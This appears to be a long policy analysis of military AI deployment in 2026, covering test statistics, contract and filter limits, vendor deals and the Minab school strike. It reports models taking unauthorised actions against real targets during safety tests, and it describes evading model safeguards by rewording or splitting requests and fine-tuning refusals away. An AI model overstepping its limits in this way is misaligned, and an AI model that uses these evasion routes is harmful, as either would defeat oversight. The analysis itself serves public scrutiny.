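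In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

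The 95% figure is not a forecast, because the models knew of no real victims, the games put them under heavy pressure, and no government is known to let a chatbot decide on nuclear use. The effect of the deadline is more useful to testers. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended version would have approved it as a cautious adviser and been wrong about how it behaved in a crisis with a deadline. The developers have since replaced all these models, so the rankings are out of date.

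### How much a clean test proves

If a team gives a model 300 realistic tasks and finds no serious error, the test still falls far short of showing that serious errors don't happen.

Let *p* be the true chance of a serious error on each task. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

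If a team runs 300 trials without a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. With 3,000 error-free trials, the bound is about 0.1%, and a single error in those 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. At a headquarters that sends the model 1,000 requests a day, a 1% rate would mean about ten serious errors a day, and a 0.1% rate would mean about one.

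The 25 power users could have run 300 trials by trying a dozen prompts each. Even if every answer had been sound, they couldn't have ruled out an error rate of nearly 1%. That might be good enough for travel forms, but it's a poor basis for approving a tool that proposes targets.

If an expert needs five minutes to check an answer, checking 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work for one person. Checking that many for each of 20 different military tasks would take 5,000 hours. To meet a 30-day deadline, the military would need about 29 full-time reviewers, almost as many people as Hegseth's civilian limit for the whole operational test office, and they would have to start again with the next model. A second AI model could do much of the marking, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

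These numbers are optimistic because real trials are seldom independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten trials. The bound also applies only to the kind of work tested, and an enemy who can choose the inputs will look for ones that make the model fail. A random sample might never include a hidden trigger, for example.

The best reply from supporters of rapid fielding is that troops who use a model on low-stakes work can produce more trials in a week than a laboratory could in a year. Hegseth's memo calls for continuous experimentation with feedback within days. This could produce excellent evidence if people checked a random sample of the answers and recorded the errors. The Pentagon mostly publishes user counts, which don't show how often the model is wrong.

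### What each channel allows a tester to do

A military that licenses a commercial model gets one that its developer has tested widely and millions of civilians have used. But developers and civilian users mostly find faults that appear in civilian tasks, and the supplier may replace the version before the military has finished its own checks.

Defence contracts are the most promising route to evaluation because they could combine what the developer and the military know. The military can supply realistic tasks, and can demand the developer's internal results and time to study a fixed version of the model. The July 2025 contracts allowed some of this exchange but didn't require it, and the 30-day target makes it harder. A contract would support evaluation much better if it made approval depend on a set number of trials without a failure for each task.

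State laboratories have experts with security clearances and can keep a version of a model for as long as they like. But the known military laboratories have published almost no results, and their testers may report to the people who want the system. Chinese military units can also keep testing one version of an open-weight model, but outsiders can't tell whether a bad result ever stops a deployment.

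## Whether limits on use hold after delivery

Testers can examine a model before a military installs it, but limits on its use have to work afterwards, on thousands of requests a day that the developer may never see. A developer can write a limit into the contract, train it into the model, or enforce it with filters that check requests and answers.

### Contracts, training and filters

A contract limit works only if somebody finds out about a breach. On a classified network, that will usually be the military or an integrator, because they keep the logs. A commander who learns of a breach can stop the forbidden use at once, but the developer can start a dispute or end the contract only after hearing about it.

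The wording of a limit also affects whether it holds. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the AI commentator thezvi, the Pentagon proposed during its talks with Anthropic to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw "as appropriate" as a way out of the promise. The Pentagon could have had a good reason for the phrase, since an enemy might learn to exploit an override, but the phrase would also have let the Pentagon decide when the promise applied.

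A limit trained into the model is part of the weights, so it works even on a computer with no connection to the developer. But the developer may not find out when the model refuses a request, or when it fails to refuse one it should have. Users can reword a request or split it into harmless-looking steps to get around the limit. Anyone who has the weights can also remove refusals, as EdgeRunner AI showed with OpenAI's open-weight model.

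A filter is a separate program, often a small model called a classifier, that scores each request or answer. It can block a request or just record the score. The people who run it can see what it flags, and they can tighten it without retraining the main model. But if the filter runs on somebody else's computers, the owner of those computers may be able to loosen it or switch it off.

### What Anthropic could see

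Claude Gov's limits on surveillance and weapons were "purely contractual", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put it, because Anthropic couldn't see prompts or change or shut down a deployed model. The court's order doesn't say whether anyone at the Pentagon read the risk scores that were hidden from Anthropic. If an officer had used Claude to watch Americans, a government server might have stored high risk scores without Anthropic learning of it.

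This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, but it also meant the company's two red lines depended largely on the Pentagon's willingness to respect them.

Thezvi gave a different account in March 2026, based on public and private sources. He wrote that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests, and that Anthropic engineers working with the military could monitor queries. The court's account is more credible because it is based on sworn evidence that the government had strong reason to contradict but didn't. However, the two accounts may describe different systems or periods.

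### OpenAI's cloud-only design

OpenAI presented its February 2026 agreement as a way to avoid relying on a usage policy. It would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety stack, and involve staff with security clearances. It would not supply a "guardrails off" model or install any model on edge devices (computers at the point of use, such as inside a drone). OpenAI said this design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers.

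If the design works as described, it gives OpenAI much more control than Anthropic had. A filter could block a forbidden request immediately, even if the user had never read the contract.

OpenAI doesn't say in its description how much its staff can see. Only people with clearances could review flagged prompts from a classified network, and they might not be free to tell the company's executives what they had read. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and still couldn't see prompts, so a clearance alone doesn't give a developer access to the logs. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". His company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not neutral, but no outside test of the filters appears to be public.

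OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device. That is true of only some designs, since a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone by radio for as long as the connection lasted. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that current large language models are too big and slow to put in a drone. OpenAI therefore gives up little for now by promising to keep its models off edge devices, though the promise could matter more as smaller models improve.

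### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Tillipman asks whether the filter or the request prevails when a safety filter blocks a lawful request. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the published text of its agreement doesn't settle the question.

According to thezvi, the Pentagon and Anthropic cared so much about "all lawful use" because they believed the phrase would stop a developer from building filters to refuse lawful requests. He didn't vouch for that reading of the law. If it is right, the surveillance ban in OpenAI's contract gives the company a legal basis for a filter that enforces the ban. OpenAI would have a weaker case for blocking a lawful use that the contract doesn't mention.

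Under Trump's June 2026 memorandum, a classifier update that suddenly blocked a whole category of requests might count as a material change that needs the government's approval. This is another difficulty, because OpenAI had described updating classifiers as part of its protection. No public document explains how the memorandum affects the contract.

Even an accurate filter will block many lawful requests. Suppose a command sends 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are forbidden, and the filter catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would stop nine forbidden requests and about 500 lawful ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct. If the filter only flagged requests for people to review, and each review took two minutes, reviewers would need about 17 hours for each day's flags.

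The officers behind those 500 requests would have good reason to complain, and the Pentagon has other suppliers. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want". OpenAI may have the right to keep a strict filter and still decide against one because it could lose the Pentagon's business to a competitor.

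### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has asked for a model that refuses less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, under which the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined there as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". In a separate document dated February 6, 2026, both sides signed off on a version also numbered P00003.

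OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon said none of its active contracts with OpenAI contained the phrase.

The government made this harder to check. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document wasn't final and promised the correct one, without giving a date. The February 27 version of the contract has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

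The signed contract probably doesn't contain the phrase, because both denials were specific and The Intercept's lawsuit could still expose a false one. But the denials don't reveal what the final text requires, and it could require fewer refusals in different words.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean a milder change, like the ones that let Claude Gov work with classified documents. To judge whether OpenAI's Mission Models are safe, outsiders would need to know which requests the models still refuse.

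### Engineers inside the military

Biddle reported that the engineers OpenAI can place with the military may work in "warfighting support settings". In its announcement, OpenAI also promised that safety and alignment researchers with clearances would be "in the loop", but did not explain what they could do.

An engineer who noticed a forbidden use would still depend on the military command for access, and secrecy rules could prevent a full report to the company. An engineer sent to make the product work may also be reluctant to tell the customer to stop using it. This arrangement of placing engineers with the command would protect people much better if the contract required engineers to report breaches and named someone who had to respond.

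The fully blacked-out section on "System Oversight" may contain such a duty, but it could instead describe how the Pentagon supervises its own users.

### Google's duty to adjust its filters

Google's agreement for classified networks apparently denies the company a veto and also requires it to help adjust its own filters when the government asks, according to The Information's report as relayed in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

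Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that prevented a lawful use. He saw no similar wording in the public part of OpenAI's contract, so on his reading OpenAI may be able to keep a filter that blocks a lawful use. But he warned that other parts of the contract might undermine OpenAI's assurances.

A commander could also ask for tighter filters, perhaps for inexperienced staff. The weakness is that Google doesn't appear to have a right to say no. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In a post quoted by Nolan, he complained that it relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

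The refusals Google trained into Gemini may last longer than its filters, because adjusting a setting is not enough to change the refusals. It is unclear whether the duty to adjust safety settings includes retraining the model.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft showed that a supplier can cut off part of a military for breaking its terms. On August 6 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said nine days later that its standard terms prohibited such use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

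Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on September 25 that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), did not name the unit, but GeekWire identified it as Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that also trained its own Arabic model.

Microsoft could stop these services because they ran on its own computers. Noticing the breach was harder, because Microsoft had promised not to look at customers' content. Its investigators worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and emails, without opening the unit's files. They found evidence about the unit's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its promise.

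Microsoft therefore needed journalists and leaks to enforce its own terms. Recordings of so many phone calls also take up a lot of storage, which shows up in billing records. An analyst's few thousand written questions to a model would be much harder to notice in those records, and on a classified American network, fewer people would be able to tip off a reporter.

The withdrawal may have had little practical effect. According to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not say how it would stop the army from moving the work to one of the army's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official said the decision had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but the army does have other subscriptions where it could put its data.

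### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may not be able to impose sanctions like Microsoft's. They share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. The contract forbids such sanctions even if the companies' own policies change, according to leaked documents described in *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a +972 Magazine investigation republished by The Wire.

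Earlier documents also suggest that the companies have little control. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites an Israeli government overview under which "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the companies' usual terms. Israel's finance ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential. Another document rules out restrictions of any kind, including "permitted use" rules, on other companies' software that the government can get through a Nimbus marketplace.

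Google knew about the problem before it won the contract. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report from January 2021 that predicted "very limited visibility" into what Israel would do with the services. The report also warned that customers could use the services for anything that didn't violate the law applying to them. That permission was close to an "any lawful use" clause, five years before Hegseth's memo. A consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal recommended keeping machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military, but Google probably could not have followed that advice under these terms.

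After Google won, a second internal report said Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away". When reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether the company could ever end the service, he said that under the tender requirements, "the answer is no".

Google has repeatedly said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and that the project isn't aimed at classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. These statements seem to conflict with the Israeli documents, though the confidential terms might preserve some of Google's usual rules. EFF, a digital rights group, says neither company has taken meaningful action over the risks. It is hard to know whether they are unable or unwilling to act.

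Nimbus should worry anyone who relies on cloud-only delivery as a safeguard. A developer that runs the filters and owns the computers may be technically able to stop a customer, but it can sign away the right to do so.

### One request through four channels

Suppose an analyst at a US military command has location records, bought from a data broker, for most of the phones in an American city. The analyst asks a model to find the phones that regularly stop at a particular mosque, infer where their owners live and work, and write a profile of each person.

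The military has bought data of this kind. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the purchase would have covered nearly a million Americans. The government treats such purchases as lawful, but Laperruque notes that no independent court has reviewed them.

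If the analyst uses the developer's ordinary cloud service under a commercial licence, the model might refuse, a filter might block the request, and the developer might notice and close the account. If the analyst uses Claude Gov on a Pentagon system, the only one of these safeguards left is that the model might refuse. The monitor might record a high risk score, but the Pentagon or its contractor would have to check the logs and act.

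The analyst could also make the request look harmless by asking the model to list where certain numbered devices spend the night, instead of asking for profiles, and then matching those places to names in another program. Refusals and filters depend on what the model receives, and a table of coordinates doesn't show whether the government got it from a broker or with a warrant.

OpenAI's defence contract bans deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through purchased personal data. In comments quoted by thezvi, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer to show how officials might get around the ban. The lawyer would argue that surveillance law covers the collection of communications, so analysing records the government already owns isn't surveillance. He would also argue that tracking and monitoring suggest watching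 somebody over time, so asking who visited a mosque on one date would be neither. Carson thought the clause would still improve on current law if applied in good faith.

Carson's argument works better for a request about a single date than for the analyst's request, which looks for a pattern of visits. But Laperruque confirms that the government has long treated only collection as surveillance. OpenAI also says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies can't use its services under this agreement, but Laperruque doubts that this limit will hold either, because an agency might ask another part of the Pentagon to run the request.

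OpenAI's filter could block the request whatever the lawyers thought, and an OpenAI engineer at the command might notice the request. If the Pentagon used Gemini, it could ask Google to adjust a filter that interfered with its work. The example is close to the issue that ended the talks with Anthropic. Thezvi reports that the Pentagon insisted to the end on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party data about Americans.

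If a government laboratory ran an open-weight model in-house, no company would see a request to profile someone improperly. The model might refuse, but engineers could fine-tune the refusal away. Someone could still find the request in the logs, and a supervisor or military lawyer could stop the work. The Air Force audited every interaction with its chatbot NIPRGPT, but its published rules dealt mainly with protecting data, so an auditor might have looked for leaked secrets and missed improper profiling. At Israel's Unit 8200, the request might have seemed routine, because the unit built its Arabic model mainly to answer questions about particular people.

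Under military-civil fusion, a PLA analyst could make the same request of a DeepSeek model on an offline network. DeepSeek wouldn't know, and its current licence doesn't forbid such use. An American who objected could go to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but a Chinese counterpart would have nobody to turn to outside the Party's control.

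## What secrecy does to red-teaming and outside knowledge

An inspector general or a congressional committee can't investigate the misuse of a military AI model until somebody discovers it. Similarly, red-teamers can't attack a model they can't access, and a developer can't fix a fault that nobody is allowed to tell it about. The harm secrecy does depends partly on the reason for it.

### Classified, commercial or simply unpublished

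Classification legally restricts information whose release could damage national security. Officials can share the information with people who have the right clearance and a need to know, but that leaves a much smaller group of testers. A student who is good at finding faults in chatbots can spend years testing the public version of Gemini without ever having access to the copy on a secret network. A developer's best safety engineers may be unable to read a report on their own model if they lack clearances.

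Trade secrecy protects information that a company could lose money by revealing, such as model weights or training methods. A general cleared to read war plans has no automatic right to know how OpenAI trained a model. The Pentagon can demand such details when it negotiates a contract, but the public usually can't, because US freedom-of-information law exempts confidential business information.

Officials also sometimes decline to publish material that is neither classified nor commercially sensitive. In August 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop publishing its weapons testing reports, which seems to be an example, since it had long released unclassified versions. This kind of secrecy is the hardest to justify, because nobody has to explain what harm publication would do, and it is also the easiest to end.

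As the Pentagon added work to its 2025 contracts with AI companies, it blacked out the descriptions of that work. Biddle reports that it cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as reasons for the redactions.

### What outsiders have learned

The Intercept obtained the most detailed public record of those contracts through a freedom-of-information suit, brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. But the record includes only one agreement for classified networks, OpenAI's.

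Even OpenAI's final terms remain uncertain. After the Pentagon disowned the document that mentioned "minimal refusal rates", Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Emil Michael, promised The Intercept a full account of how officials came to release it, but then stopped answering questions. OpenAI didn't supply the full contract.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's blacked-out pages concerned a much smaller deal. In December 2023 it paid the software company Ask Sage $109,490 for what a procurement record calls a "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". The price is public, but the laboratory wouldn't say what it had bought. 404 Media noted that the work was unclassified, so classification probably wasn't the reason for the redactions.

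Anthropic's lawsuit revealed more about how a military model works than either request did. Anthropic had to rebut a charge of sabotage, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what Claude Gov monitors and what Anthropic can't see. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have had no such reason to describe the versions they supply. Outsiders therefore know much more about the model the Pentagon was removing than about the ones that replaced it.

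A list of the military's AI uses would help outsiders decide which ones to ask about. Civilian agencies publish such lists every year, but the rules exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Biden's framework, since rescinded, required them to keep an inventory, but that inventory doesn't appear to have become public. The Brennan Center for Justice had already called Biden's rules inadequate, but even a secret inventory would have been useful to a congressional investigator with a clearance. It is unclear whether the agencies still keep one.

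Members of Congress have also asked for the contracts. On March 23, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, questioned Sam Altman about OpenAI's agreement, according to her office (2026). She wrote to Hegseth the same day. In a second letter to him on July 6, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of its classified agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

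Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20. She also asked how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information, how it compares the accuracy of companies' models, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. She requested unclassified answers as far as practicable. Her office's press release, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026), adds that she urged the seven companies other than OpenAI to publish their contracts in full.

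The Pentagon and the companies don't appear to have replied publicly, though they may have answered privately. A single senator can't compel an answer. A committee could issue a subpoena or hold back money, but Warren's party doesn't control the committees.

### Who can attack the models

The developers' own red teams have the best technical access because they hold the weights, can switch filters on and off, and can compare versions during training. They publish a lot about their commercial models, but no comparable report on Claude Gov or OpenAI's Mission Models appears to be public.

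Contractors with clearances can attack the military version of a model where it runs, if the Pentagon invites them. Their contract determines what they may see, including the weights, and their findings normally go to the customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, a bigger role as an outside check on the classified standards that the NSA sets for frontier models. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But the Pentagon funds many of them, so they would be better placed to criticise OpenAI than the Pentagon.

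The Pentagon has occasionally opened AI testing to a wider group. In early 2024 its AI office offered rewards to members of the public who found bias in chatbots. In January 2025 it announced the results of another exercise, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on military medical tasks and reported more than 800 possible faults or biases. Clinicians were a sensible choice because a doctor can notice a dangerous summary of a patient's notes that a security expert would miss. But the office did not name the models in its announcement, so civilian hospitals couldn't tell whether they were using one of them. There is no sign that the participants had the weights or worked on a classified network.

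CAISI, the government's civilian testing body for AI, often gets models with their filters weakened or removed. In May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow classified testing. The announcement doesn't mention model weights or military versions, and CAISI has published only some of its results.

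Testing without filters shows what a model could do if its filters failed. It may also be the closest public testers get to testing the less restricted versions that militaries use.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models with safeguards off, publishes more. In April 2026 its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. That summer the institute also disclosed a failure of its own. During cybersecurity tests in July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

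The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some of their safeguards. According to a summary of its report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also hadn't explicitly told the models what was off limits. The institute's researchers still didn't fully understand why the models had left the test environment. But other laboratories, including military ones, could read the report and tighten their own controls before trying something similar. A classified report would have reached far fewer of the people who run such tests.

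### The nuclear safeguards work

The best argument for secret testing is the National Nuclear Security Administration's red-teaming of Claude. After a year of testing, the agency's specialists had to help Anthropic protect the model without telling the company any secrets.

The agency wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from innocent ones about power stations or medicine. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team, which used it to build a classifier. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the agency had supplied. This let the agency check the classifier's scores without revealing more secrets, and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its customers' conversations.

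In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. All its errors were therefore missed weapons prompts, which made up 5.2% of the weapons prompts and 3.8% of the whole set. This means nearly three-quarters of the test set must have been weapons prompts, whereas hardly any conversations in real traffic are about building nuclear weapons.

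That makes the absence of false alarms less impressive. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms on 80 prompts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations, it did raise false alarms, flagging some people who were only discussing events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

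Outsiders can't repeat the test without the prompts and the list. But Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the agency. The approach could be shared because the agency's specialists had written a version of their knowledge that people without access to the secrets could use.

This work was meant to stop the public from getting dangerous help from ordinary Claude. It is much weaker evidence that secret testing makes military models reliable, because a model can refuse to provide bomb designs and still give an officer a wrong grid reference.

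The arrangement also depended on good relations between the company and the government. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson for the nuclear agency told the Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. A dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons could therefore have ended a nuclear safeguards project that neither side had complained about. The review's outcome does not appear to be public.

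### Mythos and the NSA

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It gave access to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for a wider release. It named only 12 of those organisations. On April 17, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to discuss the government's use of Mythos and Anthropic's security practices.

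Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that one of the unnamed organisations was the NSA, a Pentagon agency. Two sources said the NSA was using Mythos, and one said its use was spreading within the department. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

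There is a good safety reason for giving such an agency early access. The NSA helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, so it needs to know what a new model can do before hostile hackers get something similar. Most organisations with Mythos were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, though Axios couldn't establish how the NSA was using it. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute, which shows a body can work with intelligence agencies and still publish an evaluation of the same model.

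If Axios is right, the secrecy also hid that part of the Pentagon was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, while government lawyers argued that the company was a danger to national security. The 180-day phase-out in the Pentagon's ban was for existing products, but Anthropic announced Mythos a month after the ban.

By August the talks about Mythos were on the public record. Judge Lin wrote that the government was discussing collaboration on the model "in an array of sensitive contexts", and she counted this as evidence that officials didn't truly fear sabotage. If the talks had stayed secret, she would have had one less way to test the government's claim.

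### Faults that nobody passes on

The NSA has previously had to choose between getting a software flaw fixed and exploiting it. It reportedly knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and used it for spying, then warned Microsoft after learning that somebody had stolen the tool it used to exploit the flaw. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many users hadn't installed it.

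Language models could present the same choice. A military model usually shares a base with a commercial one, so a weakness that cleared testers find on a secret network may also exist in a chatbot that millions of civilians use. If the testers classify the finding and tell nobody outside, the public version stays vulnerable. An intelligence agency might prefer that if a foreign government used the same model.

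Trump's June 2026 order in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, under terms that include nondisclosure. The order doesn't say when officials must report a weakness they find, so that seems to be up to them.

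On August 4 the White House briefed leading AI companies on a framework for implementing the order but decided not to publish the document. Nolan reconstructed some of the contents from sources and other reports. The framework apparently covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security setting and log access to it in detail, and the developer would limit its own employees' access.

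That last measure could be valuable, because companies sometimes use powerful models internally for months before anyone outside examines them. But outsiders can't check whether the framework requires it, or complain if a company ignores it. Brad Carson, who had criticized OpenAI's surveillance clause in detail, is president of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In a statement from the group, he compared the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

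The secrecy also affects developers unequally. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company can't prepare a model for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. Groups on the left and right called for the White House to publish the framework, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it still hadn't done so in September.

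Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework would keep changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. A columnist at Semafor was less suspicious than most critics and thought officials had little to hide yet because they were still working out how to evaluate such models. That may well be true, but outside experts can help most with a testing process while it is unfinished.

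Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the test itself but none "to hide how the program works". His distinction is sensible. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, and an enemy might learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Neither the developer nor the enemy would gain much from knowing who runs the review, how a company can challenge the result, or whom the testers must tell when they find a dangerous fault.

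## Who answers when a model contributes to harm

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed most of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. American forces were using an AI-enabled targeting system that day. Nobody has shown publicly that a model caused the strike, but the case raises the question of who has to explain such a disaster, and to whom.

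### What is known about the Minab strike

Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that, of the countries in the war, only the United States is known to have. Satellite images show that the school building once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils. Staff had begun calling parents to collect their children, but many families had half an hour or less before the missiles hit.

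US officials soon told reporters anonymously that their own forces were probably responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials thought the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed.

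A later account gives software a larger role. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Pentagon investigators blamed bad intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven, Palantir's targeting system. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the unreleased review cited cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline overstates the finding, since AI was one factor among several. "Excessive use" could mean that planners trusted a record on the screen without asking for new images, or that the pace of the work left them no time to ask.

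Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he didn't know, Biddle reports. In November Iran accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude in the war, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). Iran has an obvious interest in making this accusation, which doesn't establish what happened at Minab.

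The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump suggested that Iran had probably hit the school. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but wouldn't say that the United States was at fault. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

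### The records that would show whether Claude was used

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's AI chief explained in a talk that it also suggests which unit could best strike a target and with what weapons (described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Planners can do hours or days of work in minutes with it. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so it probably had some part in the strike on Minab.

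That doesn't settle whether Claude did, because Maven contains many programs, some of which don't involve language models. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. Tillipman cites the Washington Post as reporting that Claude generated proposed targets. The difference may be small in practice if officers accept most of what the software proposes.

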